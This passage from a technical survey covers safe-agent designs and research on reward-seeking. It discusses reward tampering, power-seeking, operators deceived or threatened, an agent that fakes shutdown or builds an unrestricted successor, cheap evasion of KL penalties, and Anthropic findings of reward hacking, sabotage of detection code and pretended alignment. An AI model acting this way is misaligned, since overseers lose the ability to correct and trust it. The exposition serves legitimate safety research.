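$$u(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\,[a_t=\pi(h_{<t})]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the agent's action at step $t$ is the one $\pi$ prescribes given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the maximum utility of 1 by always following $\pi$, and any departure lowers the total, so $\pi$ is optimal under every prior. The utility function is also continuous, so it meets Wyeth and Hutter's condition. Leike and Hutter had shown that designers can make AIXI follow almost any policy by choosing its prior, but it is even easier to do this by choosing its utility function.

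One utility function of this kind makes it optimal to shut down when asked, and another makes it optimal to seize power at the first opportunity. Knowing only that an agent is optimal for some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. Turner and colleagues get predictions because they allow only rewards that depend on the present state. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, no such reward function makes switching back and forth between them the only optimal policy.

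The door example gives a different answer when the agent's goal concerns whole histories. Suppose that after choosing a door, the agent must press one of three buttons. Behind door B each button leads to a different end state, and behind door A the buttons do nothing. There are now six possible histories, three for each door. If the utility of each history is an independent random draw, each door is optimal half the time. The tendency to seek power disappears because such a utility function can assign different values to pressing different buttons behind door A, even though they have no effect. Few people would want or build a goal like that.

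Tarsney allows that an agent might care about its own conduct and dislike seeking power so strongly that no benefit would persuade it. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider a dislike of power no more likely than a liking for it, so agents we know nothing about might still choose power more often on balance. Designers do know something about their agent, because they choose what its utility function rewards. They could give a low value to every history in which the agent takes control from people, but this would remove the incentive only if the function covered every way of taking control. Mennen found the same difficulty with banning photographs in front of the camera.

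## Optimal agents compared with cautious and limited ones, 2020 to 2026

If designers could write a friendliness objective that was exactly right and give the agent a sound prior, a bounded agent would have no advantage over an optimal one. The optimal agent chooses from all policies, including any that the bounded agent could follow, so its expected utility is at least as high. For example, if a bounded agent compares 100 plans for running a hospital and the best has an expected utility of 0.8, the optimal agent can expect at least 0.8 because it considers those plans too.

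The argument also applies to caution. If asking a doctor before acting would raise expected utility, the optimal plan already includes asking. A rule that made the agent ask more often could not raise expected utility and would usually lower it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, agree that better optimisation serves people if the goal is complete. A bounded agent might do better by luck, but designers have a reason to choose one only if they suspect that the goal or the prior is wrong.

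### A goal that leaves something out

In practice, designers use a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for the intended one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a world where the things people care about all compete for limited resources and the proxy goal includes only some of those things.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four scores. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy goal is the sum of those two. The table adds invented starting scores and the assumption that no score can fall below zero.

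| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy goal | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the optimum of the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. After the middle row, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. An agent that stopped at that row would leave people better off than the optimal agent does.

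Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could take a little more from that attribute and spend it on one that counts. This may be tolerable if the lowest value is not very low. But suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as usually happens when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last. They also showed that the agent will then eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low, if some missing attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers put in the goal and whatever method the agent uses to optimise it. The proof relies on attributes competing for resources. If community well-being rose automatically with the quality of engagement,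 leaving it out of the goal would do less harm.

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change anything that its goal doesn't mention. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but designers would have to protect a long list of attributes that they could not write down. Another is to keep revising the goal. People choose the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources needed to improve them, let the agent improve those for a short time, and then choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this raises utility as long as the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and does not stop them from intervening.

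An agent that maximises its present goal may well try to stop people from switching it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a person who may switch it off. They proved that the robot always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. For shutdown they propose a stricter rule, under which the robot ranks its options by obedience to a shutdown instruction and considers its task only to break ties.

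No single scale of numbers can give obedience absolute priority over other goals. If obedience were worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 would outweigh it. AIXI's formula, which maximises one number, would therefore have to change. When outcomes are uncertain, a robot that gave obedience absolute priority might also give up all useful work to reduce its chance of disobedience by one in a billion.

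### Why weakness is not enough

The website example might suggest making agents less capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports this for agents with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. It shows that, under certain conditions, almost any such goal leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

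They define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold, which lies between what the best uninformed policy achieves and what a capable agent achieves by maximising a goal unrelated to people's wishes. To avoid catastrophe by improving the goal, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. A choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so 10,000 such choices supply at most 10,000 bits. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

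The right amount is difficult to find. In the website example, knowing when to stop requires measuring diversity and well-being, which the designers left out because they were hard to measure.

A weak agent can also do harm immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a wasteful robot that slightly raises an attribute in its goal while destroying a huge amount of another that the goal omits. The robot is a poor optimiser, since it could have used the resources it wasted, but if people cannot rule out such behaviour, their only safe choice is to switch the robot off before it starts. A limited agent with a perfect goal may still cause harm, for example by overlooking an interaction between two drugs. Random behaviour is harmless only where doing damage takes skill. Marklund and colleagues observe that a coding agent acting at random could hardly get a change to an energy grid's software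 accepted. This is because people check the changes, but random signals sent straight to the grid might do damage.

### Choosing from the best tenth

Designers can restrict how far an agent's choices depart from those of someone they trust, instead of making the agent less intelligent. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed a simple way to do this, called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by the utility function, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

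Let $P(a)$ be the trusted probability of an action and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The actions it keeps have a total trusted probability of $q$, so their probabilities must be divided by $q$ to add up to 1. All other actions get zero. For every action, therefore,

$$Q(a)\le\frac{P(a)}{q}$$

Summed over all disastrous actions, the chance of disaster is at most $1/q$ times the trusted source's chance. If the source causes a disaster once in 1,000 choices and $q$ is 0.1, the risk is at most 0.001/0.1, or one in 100. The risk reaches that level only if every disastrous action ranks in the best tenth, as might happen when a proxy goal rates disasters highly. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous, and however wrong the utility function is.

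The quantilizer can still improve greatly on its source. If the utilities of the trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the source averages 0.5 and the best tenth averages 0.95. No other rule with the same cap on each action's probability achieves higher expected utility, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows. A smaller $q$ brings more improvement but also more risk. With $q$ at 0.001, the bound in the disaster example rises to 1 and is useless.

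Risk also accumulates. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 10% for its source. After a few unusual choices, it may also reach situations where the source's good record no longer applies. Designers could apply the method once to a whole plan of 100 actions, which would keep the plan's total risk within ten times the source's. But this gives up most of the benefit. If each action's utility is independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best tenth of plans have an average total utility of about 55, while choosing from the best tenth of actions at every step gives an average of 95.

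### An agent in a sealed room

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter took a different approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), keeps the universal agent's full ability to plan but maximizes reward only within a short, isolated episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and any remaining rewards are 0.

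BoMAI plans only for the rewards of the current episode. By the time it could affect anything outside the room, it has already received all of them, so power over the outside world cannot increase its reward. The sealed room therefore protects people more than a short horizon alone would.

BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They suspect that it would greatly outperform people, who probably miss much of what they could learn from their own observations. The proof requires that the true environment and the mentor's true policy be among the hypotheses BoMAI considers.

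BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and the sealed room does not determine which. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

The remedy is a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory needed to compute what happens during an episode. A hypothesis in which the outside world affects the episode's rewards requires simulating that world during the episode, while under a harmless hypothesis the simulation can be done afterwards. If each extra cell of memory halves a hypothesis's weight, needing 30 more cells divides its weight by about a billion. As the penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually relies only on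 harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

This theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. The paper supports this by showing that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This result is consistent with the assumption but is far from a test of it on a model of the world.

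The guarantee also concerns only the long run. For the period before that, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues informally that BoMAI could learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to form dangerous plans. Even then, its answers would be convincing but not necessarily correct, because the operator who rewards it may be mistaken. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. According to the paper, the operator could defeat this threat by doing nothing after leaving, because BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator.

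### Planning for the worst case

BoMAI's safety depends on the room, so it would be little use for running a hospital. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can act outside such a room. It considers its hypotheses about the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and keeps just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a threshold β. It then judges each policy by the lowest reward that any of these hypotheses predicts, and follows the policy for which that reward is highest.

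Suppose β is 0.8 and a pessimistic agent has three hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It keeps the first two, whose probabilities total 0.9. A new treatment would yield a reward of 0.9 under the first hypothesis, 0.1 under the second and 0.9 under the third. The usual treatment would yield 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the others. An optimal agent would weigh all three hypotheses and choose the new treatment, because its expected reward is 0.66, against 0.56 for the usual one. The pessimistic agent compares each treatment's lowest reward under the two hypotheses it kept, 0.1 for the new treatment and 0.5 for the usual one, and chooses the usual one.

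Such an agent would hardly ever explore, and forcing it to explore everything would sooner or later lead to disaster. It therefore has a mentor. At each step it picks one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if, under these hypotheses, the mentor would do better than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin. The mentor also takes over if every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

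Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor has caused it first.

The proof pairs the true environment with a twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and then gives a reward of 0 forever, like the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Until the event occurs, the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true environment's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the twin, so the worst case for causing the event is 0. The agent therefore withholds a new kind of medicine until the mentor has released one. The mentor's release also shows whether the punishment is real.

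The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the twin's weight as a fraction of that. If both are 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

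The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. In one example, heads pays 1, tails pays 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter also argue that it would avoid wireheading. It might consider both that its reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard and that its reward is the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would score well under the first hypothesis but badly under the second, so an agent that judges actions by their worst case would avoid it. They call this argument informal and do not regard the matter as settled. Their agent is far too slow to run unless its hypotheses are very simple.

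### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a more practical form of restraint, training the model to earn reward but penalising it for departing from a trusted policy. They usually measure departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence, on average, an observer watching the new policy act would gain that it was not the trusted one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best policy under such a penalty as

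$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

$\pi_0(y)$ is the trusted probability of a response $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the trusted policy would never give stays impossible, but a rare one can become likely. If a response has a trusted probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0, its probability rises to about 13% with λ at 0.2 and about 96% with λ at 0.1. This method limits only an average, whereas the quantilizer caps the increase for each action.

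In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a deeper problem, which is that developers have only a model that predicts the trusted policy, not the policy itself. Even an ideal predictor has to give some probability to things that people would never do, because it can't rule them out in a new situation. An agent that maximises reward can exploit that uncertainty.

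The proof again pairs each hypothesis about how people act with a twin, which agrees with it until some simple, unprecedented event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If describing the switch takes 200 extra bits, the twin has at least $2^{-200}$ of the original's weight, so an agent can make the switch with a total KL divergence of at most 200 bits. Spread over a million actions, this is 0.0002 bits per action, so the agent could look almost perfectly faithful on average while pursuing a faulty reward without restraint.

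More data about people barely helps, because new kinds of simple events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous amounts of data. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, works worse. Even if developers had a perfect copy of the trusted policy, an agent under that limit would raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for the faulty reward.

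They also tested part of the argument on a language model called Mixtral, which played a teacher talking to a student. The teacher's reward was a second program's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the total KL divergence over each conversation to 10 or 20 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reliable 0.5. The teacher used much of the KL budget to start this behaviour and almost none to continue it.

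Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat version in about 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat version in about 85%. The experiment confirms that a trained agent can move a predictor into simple behaviour unlike a person's using few nats. It does not show that the highest-reward policies are usually simple, which the theorem also assumes. The resulting behaviour was bad but not catastrophic.

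They propose keeping the agent close to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about people gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator gives them 0.4 and 0.3, and uses the remaining 0.3 to ask for help. If the true account of people's behaviour is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the people. This also rules out any action that the people would never take.

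Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but accept that any method of this kind restricts what a superhuman system could do.

### Golden Handcuffs

Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen make their Golden Handcuffs agent similarly cautious by changing the scale of possible rewards. The agent is AIXI with a prior that allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. As it learns, the agent comes to expect rewards near the top of this range, so it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose.

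Let L be 999, and suppose the agent's usual work gives a reward of 0.9 per step with negligible risk. A new plan would probably give 1 per step, but the agent assigns a 1 in 5,000 chance that it would bring −999 per step forever. The plan's expected reward is 0.9998 × 1 − 0.0002 × 999, or about 0.8 per step, so the agent keeps to its usual work. Ordinary AIXI, which does not consider rewards below 0, would choose the new plan.

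Sometimes every available action looks dangerous. Before each action, the agent calculates the value it expects if it continues to act optimally, expressed as an average reward per step. If this value is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor chooses the next action instead. Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving −L forever. The rest of the time it can receive at most 1, so the expected value is at most

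$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)\,p$$

When L is 999, the agent is certain to hand over control to the mentor once $p$ reaches 0.002. The mentor may be a person or a trusted program, and may respond by shutting the agent down.

Mentors also take control at random, so that the agent can learn about good strategies that its prior undervalues. Such a turn begins at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,000,000. The turns slowly become longer, but the mentors' share of the actions still approaches zero, though this can take a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule used in the proof gives them about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

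### Unprecedented events and the size of the penalty

The safety guarantee applies to any event that a program can recognise from the history and the agent's next action. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program for an event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the universal computer, the optimising part of the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has caused it.

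Each environment that fits the history has a twin that behaves identically until $E$ occurs and then gives a reward of −L forever. The twin's description is about $K(E)$ bits longer, so its weight is $2^{-K(E)}$ times the original's, up to a constant factor. Since $E$ has never occurred, experience has not ruled the twin out. When L is large enough, this small probability of an enormous loss lowers the expected value of causing $E$ to −1 or less. The agent then takes another action if one is worth more than −1, and otherwise the mentor takes over.

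If $K(E)+C$ is 20 bits, L must be about a million, and if it is 100 bits, L must be about $10^{30}$. Some of the guarantee remains after a mentor first causes the event. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the optimising part cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. The agent therefore treats an event as normal only after mentors have caused it repeatedly.

The designers never tell the agent which events are bad, and they do not need to write a friendliness objective. The protection comes from the agent's caution about anything new and from its mentors, who must never cause a catastrophe. The guarantee would therefore be the same if the agent's reward were advertising revenue.

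The reward still matters for everything the guarantee doesn't cover. An agent rewarded for advertising revenue could gradually reduce a community's well-being through small changes like those its mentors had already made. Even if people can describe a catastrophe in a few words, such as "everyone dies", a program that recognised its cause in a stream of camera images and actions might be very long.

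### How well the cautious agent performs

An agent can easily be cautious if it doesn't have to be useful. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved a result about their agent's regret against the best mentor, which is how far the agent's expected results fall short of that mentor's. After $T$ steps, the regret is of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, where ε can be any small positive number. The comparison covers every mentor that takes control with more than a negligible probability, so the agent does not need to know in advance which is best.

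More exactly, the theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, and therefore the number of steps on which the agent is worse than the best mentor by more than a fixed margin. Leaving constants aside, $T^{2/3}$ is 1% of a million steps and 0.1% of a billion. The theorem also gives a weaker limit on the plain sum of shortfalls, of order $T^{5/6}$ apart from a logarithmic factor. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall tends to zero. As with the asymptotically optimal agents, the comparison starts from the agent's present position, so it does not show that the agent's earlier choices were wise.

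The constants matter because they grow with the square of L, and L doubles with each extra bit in the description of an event. If L is a million, there is one mentor, and the true environment has a starting weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit rules nothing out until about $10^{43}$ steps. This is only an upper limit, so the agent might do well much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee strong protection together with useful performance on a human timescale. Ebtekar and Cohen expect that only experiments can show whether both are possible in real tasks.

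Compared with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the new one is simpler and can learn from several mentors. Its performance theorem includes a rate, and its safety limit does not depend on how complex the true environment is. The expected number of times it hands over control for safety is also finite, however long it runs.

### Limits that its designers admit

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent. Versions that guard only against events a program can recognise quickly are computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks, which may approximate the universal prior, could be trained to show the same caution, but they report no experiments.

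The agent also cannot distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. If curing a disease would be a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor could achieve, a large enough penalty would prevent the agent from achieving it too. Bolder mentors would allow the agent to do more, but designers would first have to establish that those mentors were safe. Even a careful mentor may cause a disaster after taking over in a situation that the agent or another mentor created.

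The Golden Handcuffs agent has no direct reason to resist handing control to a mentor, because it plans as if it would always keep control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older proposal for an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. If people believed the button worked and would scrap that agent after pressing it, the agent might pretend to be switched off or seek power to protect itself. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own calculation triggers the handover. But the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

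## Whether trained systems pursue their reward signal, 2022 to 2026

The agents in the theorems seek reward because a formula defines them that way. Developers instead train a language model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The trained network might pursue the score, what the developers meant the score to measure, or neither. Experiments on trained networks cannot confirm or refute the theorems about AIXI, because these networks are neither universal nor optimal. But the experiments can test the assumption in AIXI's theory that reward becomes an agent's goal.

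### Two explanations for the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, considered an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. They imagined a box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. After the agent has worked for years, two explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward may depend on the number on the box, and therefore on the state of the world, or it may depend on the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been equal and will stay equal as long as nobody interferes.

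The agent can test which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. If the reward does not change, the agent can put the paper away and return to work. Given how the equipment works, however, the reward will jump to 1, and the agent can then get the maximum reward without improving anything. Ring and Orseau had shown that an agent would use a delusion box once it thought one likely enough to exist. Cohen and colleagues add that designers cannot prevent this suspicion by rewarding the agent honestly, because honest rewards fit both explanations.

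The argument that such an agent would seize control of its reward rests on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Disputed? |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings | Hardly, if the agent is advanced |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | Yes, because a trained network may not plan to get reward |
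| It has no strong built-in preference for the intended explanation of its rewards | Yes, because its prior or training might supply one |
| Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever is true | Yes, because people might notice the test and switch the agent off |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it | Yes, especially for agents that can do very little |
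| An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | Less so, if the gap in ability is large |

The longer an agent has left to run, the stronger its built-in preference for the intended explanation would have to be to stop it from running the test. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 per step from honest work. If the test fails, it loses one step's reward, and if the test succeeds, it gains 200. It therefore runs the test unless it considers the intended explanation at least 250 times as likely as the other. Under a universal prior, the program for the intended explanation would have to be about eight bits shorter than the program for the other. With a million steps left, it would have to be about eighteen bits shorter.

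Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that the assumption fails for a system that can take only a few actions, but points out that internet access would let it take many complex ones.

An agent that had taken the signal as its goal would try to keep the camera registering a 1 for as long as possible, so it would keep finding uses for resources that could protect the signal. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that people would lose, with none left for growing food. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this, including short horizons, imitation, quantilizers and risk aversion, and give their main worries about each.

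### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, the lead author of the first theorems on power-seeking, objected in 2022 that reward is not what a trained network tries to obtain. The objection starts from how training works. In one of the simplest methods, known as policy gradient, a program changes the network after each action by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the network gave to the action $a$ it took, $R$ is the reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A high reward makes the same action more probable next time. The reward appears only in this rule, which changes the network from outside. The network may learn to act in ways that earn reward without representing reward internally.

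Suppose a network could write an enormous number into its own reward counter, but the chance of its doing so in any one episode is one in a billion. Over a million training episodes, the chance that it ever does so is about 0.1%. If it never does, the enormous reward never occurs in training, so the training rule cannot reinforce the action. AIXI doesn't have to stumble on the action first, because it predicts the rewards of actions it has never taken.

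Turner compared the network to a person who knows that a drug would be intensely pleasant but refuses it to avoid becoming an addict. The person judges that future self by present values, just as a realistic agent judges a change to its utility function by its current one. Some learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that the training of a large network does not meet, such as trying every action in every state repeatedly.

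Critics replied that a network can learn the difference between reward and the intended task without encountering the reward counter. Real scoring is imperfect, so ordinary training contains many cases where the best-scoring answer is not the intended one, and training reinforces the best-scoring answer. The critics also thought the comparison with people was weak, because reinforcement learning is at most one of the processes that shape human wants, and drugs, unlike control of a reward signal, usually damage those who take them. Some who shared Turner's doubts added that reward is an unnatural goal for a network, since it has no obvious meaning once training ends.

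Turner's objection shows that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily want reward, though training might still produce one that does. The objection also limits the 2022 argument about the box and the camera to agents that already plan to obtain whatever their rewards turn out to depend on.

### Training against an imperfect score

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a model is optimised hard against these predictions, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its ratings,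 then optimised a language model against the small ones and checked the results with the large one.

The ratings from the small models kept rising. Those from the large model rose at first and then fell, as the theory of proxy goals would predict. When the researchers optimised by generating $n$ responses and keeping the best-rated, the large model's rating followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

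where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the rating peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 10. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of a slightly different shape, which also rose and fell. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks.

Keeping the best of several responses does not change the language model, so the same decline can occur in a system that has not learned to pursue any goal. Over-optimisation is therefore not evidence of reward-seeking. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in 2024 with methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model.

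*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models on four games, each with a different loophole in its scoring: rules that apply only in some contexts, proxy measures, reward tampering, and self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. In three of the games this is reward hacking, where an agent obtains reward by an unintended route. Exploiting the tampering game comes closer to wireheading.

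Reward hacking is also common outside experiments. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists examples such as writing the expected test answers into a program, training on the test set and downplaying problems. It describes this behavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of a system that pursues high scores.

### When cheating spreads

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on programming tasks could change a model's behaviour in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they told a model about ways to cheat, through either prompts or further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing ones where those cheats worked.

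The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, although the programming tasks had rewarded none of this. When the team had it work on code to help detect reward hacking, in a project like their own, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

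One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. So the same cheats, earning the same rewards, led to different behaviour depending on what the prompt implied about them. That fits Turner's account, in which reward shapes a network but does not determine what it will want. This is not very reassuring, though, because the untreated model became dangerous whether or not it wanted reward. The remedy may also be incomplete, as Jan Dubiński and colleagues warn in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common treatments can leave bad behaviour that reappears in particular contexts.

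A model may cheat from any of several motives, or only out of habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, because each leads a model to do well in training. It treats none of them as certain to arise. To find out whether a model acts for the sake of reward, researchers have to change what the model thinks will be rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

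### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied reward-seeking in OpenAI models. They call the process that scores a model's work its grader, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend will behave the same as one that aims for a high score.

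Telling a model what the grader rewards can lead it to disregard the user's request. In one test, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number and placed data beside the request describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But such tests are unreliable, because a model may suspect a trap. In another case, a model sided with the users, and its stated reason was that graders would reward it for doing so.

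Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, in tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42%. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

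The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, they had a language model write roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, that treated the belief as fact. The documents described only what various authorities wanted, not how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply copy behaviour it had read about.

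The researchers first taught models one belief at a time, which did not work. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain programming style. It inferred that the leaders must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal was to serve users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

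The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Suppose the feature is double quotation marks in code. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always used double quotes, whatever it had learned, would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

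A rate close to 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit, so the researchers converted rates into log-odds for most comparisons. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

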